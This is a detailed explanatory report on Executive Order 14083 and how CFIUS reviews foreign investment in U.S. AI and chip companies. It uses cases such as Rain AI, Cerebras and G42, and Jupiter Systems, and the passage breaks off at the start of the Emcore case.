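# Executive Order 14083: AI and technology risks in U.S. reviews of foreign investment

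## What the order directs and the law behind it

Executive Order 14083, which President Joe Biden signed on 15 September 2022, lists national security risks for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) to weigh when foreign investors buy American companies or stakes in them. The technologies it names include artificial intelligence, microelectronics, quantum computing and biotechnology. CFIUS had existed since 1975. In a fact sheet titled *First-Ever Presidential Directive Defining Additional National Security Factors for CFIUS to Consider*, the White House described the order as the first formal presidential direction on risk in the committee's history. According to the fact sheet, the order changed neither the committee's procedures nor its legal jurisdiction. It could still change how much attention officials pay to particular risks within the process Congress had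 already built.

### The committee and its process

The Secretary of the Treasury chairs CFIUS. The other eight voting members are the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and State, the Attorney General, the U.S. Trade Representative, and the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Director of National Intelligence supplies a threat analysis but has no vote.

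President Gerald Ford set up the committee to monitor foreign investment, but presidents had no dedicated power to block a purchase until Congress granted it in 1988, in what is now Section 721 of the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service, in *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), attributes that step largely to worry over Japanese purchases of defense-related firms. Congress gave the committee a statutory basis in 2007. In 2018 it passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which extended the committee's authority to some investments that do not give the investor control.

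Parties usually decide for themselves whether to file. They can submit a declaration, a short form that should generally not exceed five pages, or a notice, which is the full filing. The committee has 30 days to respond to a declaration. It can clear the deal, ask for a notice, open a review on its own initiative, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from the declaration alone. A notice starts a 45-day review. If the review leaves a national security risk unresolved, or if a foreign government controls the buyer, the committee normally opens an investigation of up to 45 more days, with one 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances. Section 721, codified in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, sets these deadlines.

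The committee can settle a concern through a mitigation agreement, binding conditions that the parties accept so the deal can go ahead. Before it imposes conditions, suspends a deal or sends one to the President, it must analyze the threat (what the foreign buyer may intend and be able to do), the vulnerability (what could be exploited in the American business) and the consequences for national security if someone exploited it.

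If no agreement would be adequate and the parties will not abandon the deal, the President has 15 days to announce a decision. The President can block a deal, or force a sale after closing, only after making two findings. The first is that there is credible evidence that the foreign buyer might take action that threatens to impair national security. The second is that other laws, apart from the main emergency economic powers statute, do not give the government adequate means to deal with that threat. Courts cannot review these findings or the action the President takes based on them. Presidents have rarely used this power. The Congressional Research Service counted 11 prohibitions by August 2026.

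Parties file voluntarily because clearance brings a "safe harbor". CFIUS explains in its annual report on 2025 that neither the committee nor the President will reopen a cleared deal except in specific circumstances, such as a material misstatement in the filing. A deal that nobody files, known as a non-notified transaction, has no such protection, and the committee can review it years after closing.

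### Which deals the committee can review

A "covered transaction" is a deal that CFIUS has legal authority to review. Apart from certain real estate purchases, the two main kinds are deals that could give a foreign person control of any U.S. business and smaller stakes that carry certain rights in sensitive businesses. A later change in an investor's rights can also qualify, as can a deal structured to evade review.

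Control means the power to decide important matters, whether or not the investor uses it. The size of the investor's stake alone does not determine control. The Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) gives the example of a foreign fund that controls a company after buying seven percent of its voting shares, together with the right to terminate its significant contracts. In another example, an investor with 13 percent, one of seven board seats and only standard minority protections does not control the company.

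FIRRMA added the smaller stakes, which the regulations call covered investments. The target must be a "TID U.S. business", one that deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must also gain at least one of the following:

- access to material technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, the right to nominate someone to one, or the right to send an observer;
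- involvement, beyond voting shares, in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data.

The rules on non-controlling stakes set no minimum percentage. A four percent stake with a board observer qualifies for review if the company makes a critical technology, while a purely passive purchase of seven percent on the open market does not. Investors from a few allied countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) can be exempt from these rules, but not from the rules on control.

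Some transfers of technology fall outside the committee's jurisdiction. A foreign company that buys only an American firm's proprietary software has not acquired a U.S. business under the regulations, but it has if it also acquires the firm's customer lists, trademarks and promotional material. A license to manufacture with American technology is also not a covered transaction on its own. Export controls may still stop transfers the committee cannot review.

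"Critical technologies" is a closed legal category, distinct from the order's list of sectors, that Congress built mainly from export control lists. It covers weapons and defense services on the U.S. Munitions List, and items on the Commerce Control List that the government restricts under multilateral agreements or for reasons of regional stability or surreptitious listening. It also includes certain nuclear equipment and materials, certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and "emerging and foundational technologies" that the government controls under a 2018 export law. Artificial intelligence as such is not on the list. A company that designs advanced chips may well fall into the category because of how export officials classify those chips, but a company that writes AI software that no control list covers does not. The software company can still be a TID business if it holds enough sensitive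 personal data.

The category also determines when filing is mandatory. Under the eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, the current text of the rule, parties must file if the American business makes or designs a critical technology that it would need U.S. authorization to export to the investor, or to certain large holders of voting interests in the investor. In one of the rule's examples, exports to the buyer's country need no license, but the parties must file because exports to the country of its 25 percent shareholder do. Parties must also file when a foreign government has a substantial interest in an investor that is buying a substantial interest in a TID business. In both cases, the committee must receive the filing at least 30 days before closing.

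### Section 2: supply chains and technological leadership

Section 1 of the White House's *Executive Order 14083* (2022) states a policy of welcoming foreign investment and warns that a deal that looks purely commercial may carry an unacceptable risk because of the laws, intentions or capabilities of the foreign parties behind it. The section names no country, but the Congressional Research Service, in *CFIUS* (2026), reads the order as aimed at behavior common in Chinese investment. That seems right, because the later sections closely fit that behavior.

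Section 2 elaborates on two factors already in the statute. Section 721 has long allowed the committee to consider how foreign control of domestic industries affects the country's capacity to meet its security needs. Section 2(a) applies that idea to supply chains, expressly including those outside the defense industry. Biden directed the committee to consider how involved the foreign buyer already is in the relevant American supply chain, how concentrated its ownership there is, what the United States can make for itself, whether alternative suppliers exist at home or in allied countries, and whether the target sells to the government, defense contractors or the energy sector.

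Section 2(b) covers the other existing factor, the effect of a deal on American technological leadership in areas that bear on national security. The committee is to consider whether the deal involves technologies "fundamental" to that leadership. Under section 2(b)(iii), it must also consider whether the deal "could reasonably result in future advancements and applications in technology" that undermine national security. For example, a well-funded buyer might use a prototype with no military use today to develop one that has. The Congressional Research Service infers that the committee should look at what the foreign side gains as well as what the United States loses. A purchase could fill a gap in a rival's semiconductor industry even if it left American capability intact.

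The order names artificial intelligence only in section 2, once in the supply chain list in section 2(a)(ii) and once in the leadership list in section 2(b)(ii), each time between microelectronics and biotechnology. Neither passage defines the term. Section 5 gives the order's terms the meanings they have in Section 721 and the regulations, but the statute does not define AI, and AI is not among the 56 defined terms in the regulations, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Title 31*. The committee can therefore treat a chip designer, a model developer or a data-labeling firm as an AI business under the order.

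Section 2(b)(iv) also requires the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to periodically publish a list of technology sectors that it considers fundamental to American leadership. The committee must consider the list, as appropriate. By September 2026 the list covered 14 areas. It is much broader than the legal category of critical technologies, and including a sector on it does not make any filing mandatory.

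### Section 3: cumulative investment, cybersecurity and data

Section 3 adds three factors that the statute's numbered list lacked: patterns of recent transactions, new cybersecurity vulnerabilities and the exposure of Americans' sensitive data. Congress had already suggested in FIRRMA that the committee may consider them. The order cites each of the FIRRMA passages and replaces "may" with "shall".

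Section 3(a) addresses cumulative investment. A series of purchases can hand a sector to foreign buyers "part-by-part" even when no single purchase looks alarming. In the White House's example, the threat may be comparatively low when a foreign company or country buys one firm in a sector, but much higher when it buys several. The committee can ask the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration to analyze the industry and the foreign buyer's recent deals in it. This is useful because a case officer reviewing a single filing would not otherwise see the pattern.

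Section 3(b), on cybersecurity, directs the committee to consider whether a deal would give the investor, or someone connected to the investor, access to systems or databases that could be used to tamper with sensitive data, interfere with elections or critical infrastructure, or sabotage energy networks. The committee must also look at the security practices of both sides, because a careless American target can raise a deal's risk just as a hostile buyer can.

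Section 3(c) covers sensitive data, including health, biological and digital identity data. The regulations define anonymized data as data from which all personal identifiers have been completely removed. But a buyer with other large data sets and good analytical tools may now be able to work out whose records they are by matching them against those data sets. The order therefore extends to data that "could be identifiable or de-anonymized", and to data about sub-populations that could be used to target a group. The Congressional Research Service considers this definition broader than the one in the committee's regulations, and thinks it gives officials reason to test a company's assurance that it holds only anonymized records. Better AI presumably makes such matching easier, although section 3(c) mentions only "advances in technology".

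All five factors refer to an investor's "relevant third-party ties", which are commercial, investment, non-economic or other links to foreign persons or governments that might cause the particular deal to pose a threat. A foreign connection is therefore not disqualifying in itself. But an investor's nationality alone may not show whether a deal is risky, because a fund in a friendly country may be harmless itself and still answer to a partner who is not.

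### What legal force the order has

The order typically directs that the committee "shall consider, as appropriate" a particular risk. "Shall" makes the instruction mandatory, but "as appropriate" leaves the committee much discretion. An official could judge cybersecurity irrelevant to the purchase of a lithium mine, but would be disobeying the President by ignoring it in a deal for a cloud provider. Section 3(c)(i), on whether an investor in a business with sensitive data might misuse its position, omits "as appropriate", which arguably makes it the firmest instruction in the order. The difference probably matters little, since even there the committee is only required to consider the risk, not to reach a particular result.

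The order's wording follows the statute. Section 721 requires the committee to consider a list of factors "as appropriate", and the list ends with an open clause, subsection (f)(11), covering any other factors that the President or the committee finds appropriate, either generally or in a single case. That clause is the natural legal basis for section 3. Biden could add cumulative investment to the list without new legislation, and a later president could remove it the same way. The committee could also have weighed all of these risks before September 2022. The White House called the lists of factors illustrative and noted that CFIUS may consider any national security risk that arises from a deal within its jurisdiction. How much the order changed in practice is disputed.

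Two clauses near the end limit the order's effect. Section 6(c) leaves the committee's jurisdiction unchanged, so a passive stake in an AI company that fell outside review before the order was signed on 15 September 2022 still fell outside it afterward. Under section 6(d), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company cannot use the order to sue over officials' failure to consider a supply chain's resilience, nor can a rival bidder use it to sue over a deal they cleared too quickly.

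Outsiders would struggle to detect such a lapse. Section 721 bars the government from publishing what the parties file, with narrow exceptions. Before 2018, the committee's certifications to Congress had to identify the factors that had decided each case. FIRRMA replaced that duty with a certification that all relevant national security factors have received full consideration. Certain members of Congress can still ask for a briefing on a finished case, but there is no routine record of which of the order's factors decided it, not even a confidential one for Congress.

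Section 4 of the order requires the committee to regularly review its processes, practices and regulations, and to periodically report the results, with any policy recommendations, to the President's national security adviser. It does not require the committee to publish the results. In 2026 CFIUS still listed the order among its governing documents, alongside the investment policy that President Donald Trump issued in February 2025.

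### An invented deal

In a hypothetical deal, a venture fund managed from Singapore has raised a third of its money from two Chinese limited partners, investors who put in capital but do not run the fund. A provincial government owns one of them. Over three years, the fund has bought passive stakes of five and six percent in two American AI chip designers. It now agrees to buy four percent of a third designer, with the right to send an observer to board meetings. The third company's chip designs are on the Commerce Control List for reasons of regional stability.

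The five factors matter only if the committee has jurisdiction. It does here, because the company designs a critical technology and the fund gets a board observer, which makes this a covered investment. If the company would need a license to export its designs to Singapore, the parties must file. If not, and if no large holder behind the fund triggers the filing requirement, they may close without filing and accept the risk of a later review.

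To assess supply chain risk, the committee would ask who buys the chips and who else could supply them. An investor with a four percent stake cannot cut off deliveries, so the concern is probably modest unless the company is the only source of a part that defense contractors need.

Technological leadership is a more serious concern. Microelectronics and AI are both on the order's list, and an observer at board meetings may hear about designs that are years from sale. The test of future advances applies directly, so officials would ask what a Chinese chipmaker could build sooner if it knew which approaches the American company had tried and dropped. Whether the observer would pass anything on falls under third-party ties, so officials would look at the fund's agreements with its partners, including whether the partners can demand technical reports or have a say in who the observer is. If a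 partner gained access to the company's nonpublic technical information through the fund, that partner's indirect stake could itself be a covered investment.

The order affects this deal most through its cumulative factor. The purchase is a small stake in one company of many, but together with two earlier stakes it gives a single fund a position in three competing designers. The earlier stakes were passive and outside the committee's jurisdiction, and the order does not change that. However, section 3(a) refers to "multiple acquisitions or investments" in a sector without requiring that each one was open to review, so officials can apparently consider the earlier stakes as context when they review the third.

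The cybersecurity risk depends largely on what the observer receives. A login to the network that holds the design files poses more risk than board papers sent by email. Sensitive data may hardly come up, because a chip designer has few records about the public. It would matter more if the company also ran a cloud service on which hospitals trained models with patient records, even records without names. Otherwise, the words "as appropriate" let the committee spend very little time on sensitive data.

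The committee might clear the deal or ask for conditions like those it reported using in 2025, such as limits on the transfer of technical information, restrictions on communication between the company and the investor, and government approval before the investor increases its stake. The fund could also give up its observer. If it kept no other special rights and no access to technical information, its four percent would be a passive holding like the other two, and the committee would have no jurisdiction over it, however risky the deal looked under the five factors.

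## Gulf investment in AI companies: Rain AI and Cerebras

Two real cases resemble that hypothetical deal. In each, a Gulf investor bought or tried to buy a minority stake in a Californian designer of AI chips, and the reported concern was more about the investor's ties to China than about the Gulf state. CFIUS has not explained its reasoning in either case, so any match with the order's factors is inferred from the facts of the deal.

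### Prosperity7's stake in Rain AI

Rain AI was an early-stage startup designing chips inspired by the brain, which would save power by moving data less. OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman was an early investor. In 2022 Prosperity7, a $1 billion venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, led a $25 million funding round for Rain. According to Bloomberg News' *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023), CFIUS later told the fund to unwind the deal. The fund sold its shares to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm.

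The account of the review relies on anonymous sources. The companies did not answer questions, and CFIUS would not discuss the case. The sale is better supported because the data firm PitchBook also recorded it.

No President issued an order over Rain, so Prosperity7 probably sold its stake under an agreement with CFIUS or to avoid a referral to the White House. CFIUS probably had not cleared the investment earlier, since clearance would normally have protected it. The basis for CFIUS's jurisdiction is not public. A fund that leads a startup's round often gets a board seat or an observer, and either would have given CFIUS jurisdiction if Rain's designs counted as critical technology.

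Rain announced the round in February 2022, seven months before Biden signed the order. Bloomberg News reported on 30 November 2023 that CFIUS had given its instruction "sometime over the past year", so the instruction came after the order. Officials may well have used the order, but they did not need it, because Section 721 already let them review a closed deal that they had not cleared and already listed technological leadership among the factors to consider.

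The United States had also banned sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and CFIUS was examining several multibillion-dollar deals involving Middle Eastern wealth funds. Either change would have made a Saudi stake in an AI chip designer look riskier, even without the order. Showing that the order was decisive would require the committee's own analysis, or at least a very similar stake that it had knowingly left alone shortly before September 2022, and neither is public.

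The facts still fit some of the order's factors. Rain worked on both AI and microelectronics, which section 2(b) names as fundamental to technological leadership. Its technology was years from mattering commercially, if it ever would, so the order's test of future advances seems to fit Rain better than a test of existing military use. As for third-party ties, Aramco had invested billions of dollars in China's energy sector, and Saudi Arabia was trying to attract Chinese technology companies. This is fairly weak evidence that chip designs would pass from a venture fund in one part of Aramco to a Chinese chipmaker. Officials may have had better evidence or thought the possibility was enough.

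### G42's planned purchase of Cerebras shares

The Cerebras case is much better documented because the company had to describe it to investors before listing its shares. Cerebras makes each AI processor from an entire silicon wafer, whereas other companies cut a wafer into many chips. Its main customer was G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, which accounted for 83 percent of revenue in 2023, according to GovCon Wire's *Cerebras Likely to Delay Plans of Going Public*, and 85 percent in 2024.

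According to Cerebras's share prospectus (2026), an entity affiliated with G42 agreed in May 2024 to buy 22,851,296 preferred shares for $335 million, or $14.66 a share, subject to regulatory approval. The purchase would have given G42 a little over five percent of the company. G42, which was also a Cerebras customer, received an option to buy more shares at a 17.5 percent discount if it ordered between $500 million and $5 billion of additional products and services, and the number of shares it could buy rose with the size of its orders. A separate agreement from the same month contained commitments on prices and volumes.

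G42 had worked closely with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. A late March 2025 Reuters story carried by CP24, *Cerebras IPO further delayed as U.S. national security review drags on*, reported that Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 was cleared only after G42 cut ties with Huawei and accepted a security agreement with Washington. EnterpriseAM reported that the agreement also required G42 to sell all its Chinese investments. G42 had therefore officially ended these ties by the time CFIUS reviewed Cerebras, and the remaining question was how much to trust that it had done so.

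Cerebras and G42 filed a joint notice with CFIUS in July 2024. In September they changed the deal so that G42 would receive non-voting shares with otherwise the same rights. They argued that a purchase of non-voting shares needed no review, and asked to withdraw the notice. CFIUS agreed to the withdrawal six months later.

Meanwhile, Cerebras's plan to list in mid-October 2024 fell through. Investors dislike buying into a company when they don't know whether its largest customer will soon become a large shareholder. The process took about eight months from notice to withdrawal. The law firm Dechert, in its *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), advises clients to expect a notice to add three and a half to five months to a deal, including preparation.

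Part of the delay probably had little to do with the deal's risks or with Executive Order 14083. Reuters reported that approval had seemed close in late 2024. Then the administration changed, and the post of assistant Treasury secretary for investment security, which oversees CFIUS, was vacant. The remaining staff had the authority to approve the purchase, but several lawyers who handle CFIUS cases told Reuters that G42's history with Huawei made doing so politically risky. National security lawyers also cited the mass layoffs of federal workers as a reason for caution.

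### Whether CFIUS cleared the deal

On 31 March 2025 Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS. Bloomberg Law ran the headline *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025), but NBC Miami reported that the companies had withdrawn their notice because they did not believe CFIUS had jurisdiction over non-voting shares.

The prospectus does not fully support either version. Cerebras disclosed that it and G42 agreed in principle to further changes after discussions with CFIUS in the first quarter of 2025. G42 would leave the agreement it shared with the other investors and, if it went ahead with the purchase, sign a new one for non-voting shares. The companies would also remove the price and volume commitments from their commercial agreement. Based on these representations, CFIUS granted the request to withdraw on 27 March 2025.

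The committee therefore ended its review without clearing the purchase. NBC Miami correctly reported the companies' legal position, but CFIUS was free to disagree with it, and agreeing to the withdrawal does not show that CFIUS accepted it. A withdrawn notice brings no safe harbor, so if G42 had then bought the shares and also gained, for example, a board observer, CFIUS could have opened a new review.

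G42 never bought the Cerebras shares. The purchase had not closed by 15 April 2025, after which either side could end the agreement. The companies later removed G42 from the agreement and canceled the option and the commercial agreement. It is therefore wrong to cite Cerebras as a case in which CFIUS approved a $335 million Gulf investment, and too strong to say that CFIUS blocked one.

It is unclear why the companies let the date pass. The security review used up most of the time available, and the rise in the shares' value may also have contributed. Cerebras valued the shares at $30.56 each at the end of 2024, more than twice what G42 was due to pay, so G42 had a strong financial reason to close and Cerebras had much less of one. In September 2025, Cerebras began selling preferred shares to other investors at $36.23.

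Bloomberg Law's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025) reported that Cerebras withdrew its application in October 2025. The company had closed a $1.1 billion private funding round days earlier. It went public in May 2026, selling 30 million shares at $185 each. The review explains the delay up to March 2025 but does little to explain the next fourteen months.

Cerebras remained financially tied to Abu Dhabi. G42's share of its revenue fell to 24 percent in 2025, but the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which accounting rules treat as a related party of G42, supplied another 62 percent. Together they supplied 86 percent of revenue, which had grown much larger. Cerebras also gave G42 warrants, or rights to buy about 3.5 million non-voting shares at one cent each. G42 exercised them in January and April 2026, which left it with about 15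 percent as many shares as it had originally planned to buy, worth about $650 million at the offering price.

### Which rights bring a minority stake within reach

The companies' argument about non-voting shares is only partly right under the regulations. Voting rights matter to control, and a non-voting stake of around five percent is unlikely to give control by itself. But the rules also cover smaller stakes in sensitive businesses if the investor gets technical access, board rights or a say in decisions by means other than voting. They therefore apply to an investor that has no votes but has a board observer.

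An investor can also get influence from a contract. The regulations count contractual arrangements among the possible means of control, and a customer that supplies 85 percent of a company's revenue can press for things that an ordinary five percent shareholder cannot, such as early access to designs or first claim on scarce machines. It is not publicly known whether G42 ever did so. Still, the order of events suggests that officials cared about this relationship. G42 had given up its votes by September 2024, but the review continued. CFIUS let the companies withdraw only after they also agreed to drop the price and volume commitments and to take G42 out of the investors' joint agreement.

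The last concessions probably mattered, because the prospectus ties the withdrawal to the companies' representations. But they may have been minor, and the committee may simply have been slow during a change of government.

If this is right, the closest match in the order is third-party ties, because G42's links to Huawei made its influence over an American chip designer a concern. Technological leadership is the next closest, since Cerebras works on both AI and microelectronics and few companies can make anything like its processor. The supply chain factor is a weaker match. Section 2(a) deals mainly with a foreign acquirer that could cut off American customers, whereas G42 was a customer that could have bought much of Cerebras's output, though officials could reasonably treat that as a supply risk too. Cybersecurity and sensitive data have no obvious relevance based on the public facts.

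The regulations use the term "voluntary notice" for full filings in general, so the parties' use of it does not show that filing was optional. If G42's stake had carried one of the three kinds of rights, export controls would very likely have made filing mandatory.

### Chips, model weights and critical technologies

In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs most export controls, updated its licensing rules for certain semiconductors. Cerebras told investors that the rules cover certain components of its products and apply to exports to a group of countries including the United Arab Emirates. The government controls advanced AI chips for reasons of regional stability, and CFIUS treats items controlled on that ground as critical technologies. A company that designs such chips is therefore almost automatically a sensitive business. Because exports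 of the chips to an Emirati investor need a license, the parties must file with CFIUS if the investor acquires a stake with the relevant rights.

The export rules also cover risks that CFIUS cannot. Cerebras has licenses to ship its systems to G42 and the university, on condition that all three take strict precautions against diversion. These conditions apply whether or not G42 owns shares in Cerebras. They probably matter more than the outcome of the $335 million purchase to the risk that computing power might reach China through Abu Dhabi.

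Unlike a chipmaker, a company that develops AI models usually has as its most valuable asset the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. For most of the time the order has been in effect, no export control covered weights in general, so they did not make a developer a critical technology business. Export controls generally do not apply to weights that a company publishes for anyone to download. Cerebras, for example, has released some of its own models under open-source licenses, while it has needed government permission to export its machines.

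In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule set new limits on chip exports and controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It listed regional stability as a reason for the control, which would have brought the leading American developers into the critical technologies category and required filings for some foreign investments in them.

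The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Cerebras told investors a year later that the Bureau still planned to issue new rules on these exports but that no details were available. In practice, no general control on model weights was operating in May 2026.

A promise not to enforce a rule does not remove an entry from the control list, and the CFIUS definition depends on what the list contains. Until the Bureau formally removes the entry on weights, a cautious lawyer might still treat a developer of the largest closed models as a critical technology business. It would be odd for CFIUS to insist on this, however, when the Commerce Department, one of its own members, has said it will not enforce the control.

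### Gulf stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Gulf funds have invested in these three American model developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology fund, joined OpenAI's funding round in October 2024. MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority joined xAI's round that December, and the Qatari fund joined Anthropic's in September 2025. Announcements of such rounds list the investors but seldom their rights, so the test can only be applied conditionally.

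The first question is whether the developer counts as a sensitive business. If its model weights are not a critical technology, it is more likely to qualify through the personal data it holds. The regulations treat identifiable health information as sensitive when a company holds it on more than a million people. The developer of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, many of whom ask about their symptoms, could easily exceed that threshold. A developer might also fall into the critical technologies category by designing its own advanced chips, but OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras to design future models for future Cerebras hardware does not obviously amount to chip design.

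If the developer qualifies, review depends on whether the fund received a right such as a board observer seat or access to unpublished training methods, not on how much it paid. Even with such a right, the fund might not have to file. The filing rule for foreign governments applies only when a government holds at least 49 percent of the investor and the investor buys at least 25 percent of the votes in the American business. Gulf state funds meet the first condition, but a minor participant in a large funding round would not meet the second. The same stake with the same rights could therefore require a filing at Cerebras but not at a company that only develops models.

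News coverage does not reliably show whether CFIUS examined any of these stakes, because the committee does not announce its reviews. The public knows the details of G42's case mainly because Cerebras wanted to list its shares. When no review of an investment is reported, CFIUS may have cleared it, a filing may have been judged unnecessary, or a review may have taken place without being leaked.

If the committee did have jurisdiction, the order's most obvious factor would be technological leadership, and sensitive data would matter far more than it did with the chip designers. The cumulative factor may fit best, because MGX and the Qatari fund have each invested in at least two competing developers. MGX invested in OpenAI and xAI, and the Qatari fund in xAI and Anthropic.

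## Presidential orders against two buyers: Jupiter Systems and Emcore's chip business

President Trump has ordered two buyers to give up American technology businesses they already owned. In July 2025 he told Suirui, a video-conferencing company in Beijing, to sell Jupiter Systems. In January 2026 he told HieFo, a Delaware company controlled by a Chinese citizen, to sell a chip business it had bought from Emcore. Neither purchase involved an AI company, but Executive Order 14083 names microelectronics, which includes Emcore's chips, alongside AI. The Jupiter case also produced a much larger public record than the reviews of Rain and Cerebras, because the government had to go to court to enforce the President's decision.

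### Suirui's purchase of Jupiter Systems

Jupiter, a California company with about 30 employees, makes processors that arrange many video feeds across a wall of screens, mostly for command centers. The Wire China (2026) reported that Jupiter had sold products to every branch of the U.S. military and to a government laboratory involved in nuclear weapons research, and that the Army used its software in 40 systems.

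Suirui bought Jupiter from the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn for $7.5 million in a deal that closed on 28 February 2020. No one notified CFIUS. According to a person familiar with the matter, Suirui thought the deal was too small to be worth reporting and that compliance might cost too much. That was a poor decision for a Chinese company buying a military supplier, because CFIUS can review a deal even if the price is low.

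CFIUS staff first wrote to Jupiter in March 2024, and the companies filed a notice that October. According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2026), the committee found in December 2024 that someone who compromised Jupiter's products might read government data or disable the military and critical infrastructure systems that contain them. The committee was also worried about China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company that held 8.9 percent of Suirui and could appoint one of its directors. The Defense Department lists China Mobile as a Chinese military company.

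At that point CFIUS was still willing to let Suirui keep Jupiter. It proposed a mitigation agreement under which Suirui would become a passive owner with restricted access to Jupiter's products, data and systems. Jupiter's top executives would have to be U.S. citizens, outside auditors would check its cybersecurity, and the company would publicly disclose its foreign ownership. The companies refused. In January 2025 CFIUS rejected their notice because they had answered its questions late, and they declined to file another.

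The Treasury opened a review on its own initiative on 7 April 2025. During that review, the committee decided that no conditions would be enough and that Suirui had to abandon the purchase. The complaint does not explain the change, but the companies' conduct was probably a major reason. Suirui had stopped talking to officials, and a mitigation agreement works only if officials trust the owner to keep it.

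Accounts differ on whether Suirui ever misused its position. Jupiter's former chief executive told The Wire China that he had refused to hand over Jupiter's software code and customer data, which Suirui's founder had wanted. A former head of sales, who describes himself as loyal to that chief executive, said Suirui got access to both after installing a replacement. Jupiter's senior director of operations told the court that Suirui had watched the finances but had not sought to change or access the engineering, software or technical data. When a lawyer asked a CFIUS official in court whether there had been a breach through Jupiter's products, the official said she could not answer without discussing classified information.

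Trump's order of 8 July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Acquisition of Jupiter Systems, LLC by Suirui International Co., Limited* (2025), gave Suirui 120 days to sell everything it held in Jupiter, including source code and customer contracts. Suirui could keep assets that Jupiter's Hong Kong and Shenzhen subsidiaries had acquired or created since the purchase. The order immediately barred Suirui's staff from Jupiter's code, computer systems and American facilities. After a sale, Suirui would have to certify that it had transferred or destroyed its copies of the code. CFIUS had 30 days to object to any proposed buyer, and it could inspect records and interview employees in the meantime.

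### The failed sale and the first enforcement suit

In September 2025 Suirui asked for 90 more days to sell Jupiter Systems, and the Defense and Treasury departments gave it 60. They later moved the deadline to 3 February 2026 and said they would consider more time only if Suirui produced a full set of sale terms by 20 January. Suirui did not produce the terms or complete the sale by those dates.

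Beijing's interest in the sale was part of the difficulty. Suirui's founder told American officials that he reported each meeting with them to the Chinese authorities. He said the authorities were watching the sale as closely as the disputed sale of Li Ka-shing's Panama ports. Jupiter talked to at least three Emirati companies without result. According to court filings, the American company NanoLumens proposed buying Jupiter for less than $10.5 million, and Suirui turned it down. Jupiter's director of operations testified that Suirui did not expect Beijing to approve an American buyer. NanoLumens's chief executive remembers only "limited exploratory discussions", so the offer may have been less firm than the filings suggest.

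The Justice Department sued Suirui and Jupiter on 9 February 2026. Section 721 has let the Attorney General enforce presidential orders in court since 1988, but the department said this was its first such case. It asked the court to force a sale and to appoint a receiver, an outside manager who would run Jupiter under the court's supervision while the case continued.

The companies could not contest the President's findings, because the statute exempts them from judicial review. They argued instead that CFIUS had denied them due process by giving them a summary of its unclassified evidence and withholding the record behind it. The federal appeals court in Washington had held in 2014, in a case brought by the Chinese-owned company Ralls, that CFIUS must tell the parties its concerns, show them the unclassified evidence and let them respond. The government replied that the district court could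 not hear the companies' argument, because Section 721 sends challenges to that appeals court.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) describes Judge Amir Ali's ruling of 26 May 2026. Ali ruled against the government on one important point, holding that nothing in Section 721 stops a company from raising a constitutional defense when the government sues it. But he found that the committee's letters had disclosed its concerns and the unclassified evidence it relied on, and that the companies had a chance to answer. He concluded that the government was likely to win and put Jupiter into receivership.

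To get a receiver appointed before the case ended, the government also had to show that waiting would cause irreparable harm. Suirui had a reasonable objection, since it had owned Jupiter for six years and the government had not shown that it had done anything harmful in that time. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026), Ali did not accept the government's assertion of harm as sufficient by itself, but he accepted that Jupiter's products could be compromised while Suirui controlled the company. Because the danger came from Suirui's control, the government did not have to prove misconduct. On this reasoning, a clean record does little to help an owner once a President has made the findings.

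The ruling is preliminary, and Suirui has appealed. Suirui still owns Jupiter but no longer controls it. On 3 June, Ali refused to suspend the receivership during the appeal. A week later, the companies filed their formal answer, in which they added a claim that the government was taking their property unlawfully.

Jupiter may not last until the end of the case. The receiver reported on 17 June that Jupiter's cash would run out by mid-July. In August, The Wire China reported that the company was close to bankruptcy, had recently held less than $1 million in the bank, and had found only one source of rescue money, Suirui.

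Trump's order had contributed to this. The Air Force suspended purchases from Jupiter in 2025, citing the order, although part of the Defense Department was buying again by December. Suirui could have avoided much of the damage by accepting the conditions in 2024 or selling on time. Still, the case began as an effort to make Jupiter a safe supplier, and if the company fails, the military will lose a supplier it has relied on for more than two decades.

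The statute sets no deadline for the President to undo a deal that the committee never cleared, and the court was willing to remove an owner six years after closing. But neither the President nor the court can ensure that there is an acceptable buyer. Where a foreign government can also discourage the sale, a small company may fail before the process ends.

### HieFo's purchase of Emcore's chip business

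The second purchase was even smaller. On 30 April 2024 Emcore, an aerospace and defense company based in New Jersey, sold HieFo its digital chips business and its operations for designing, making and processing indium phosphide wafers. The Washington Examiner's *Trump blocks HieFo from acquiring Emcore chip assets over national security concerns* (2026) put the price at $2.92 million. The sale included a chip factory, according to Debevoise's *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business* (2026).

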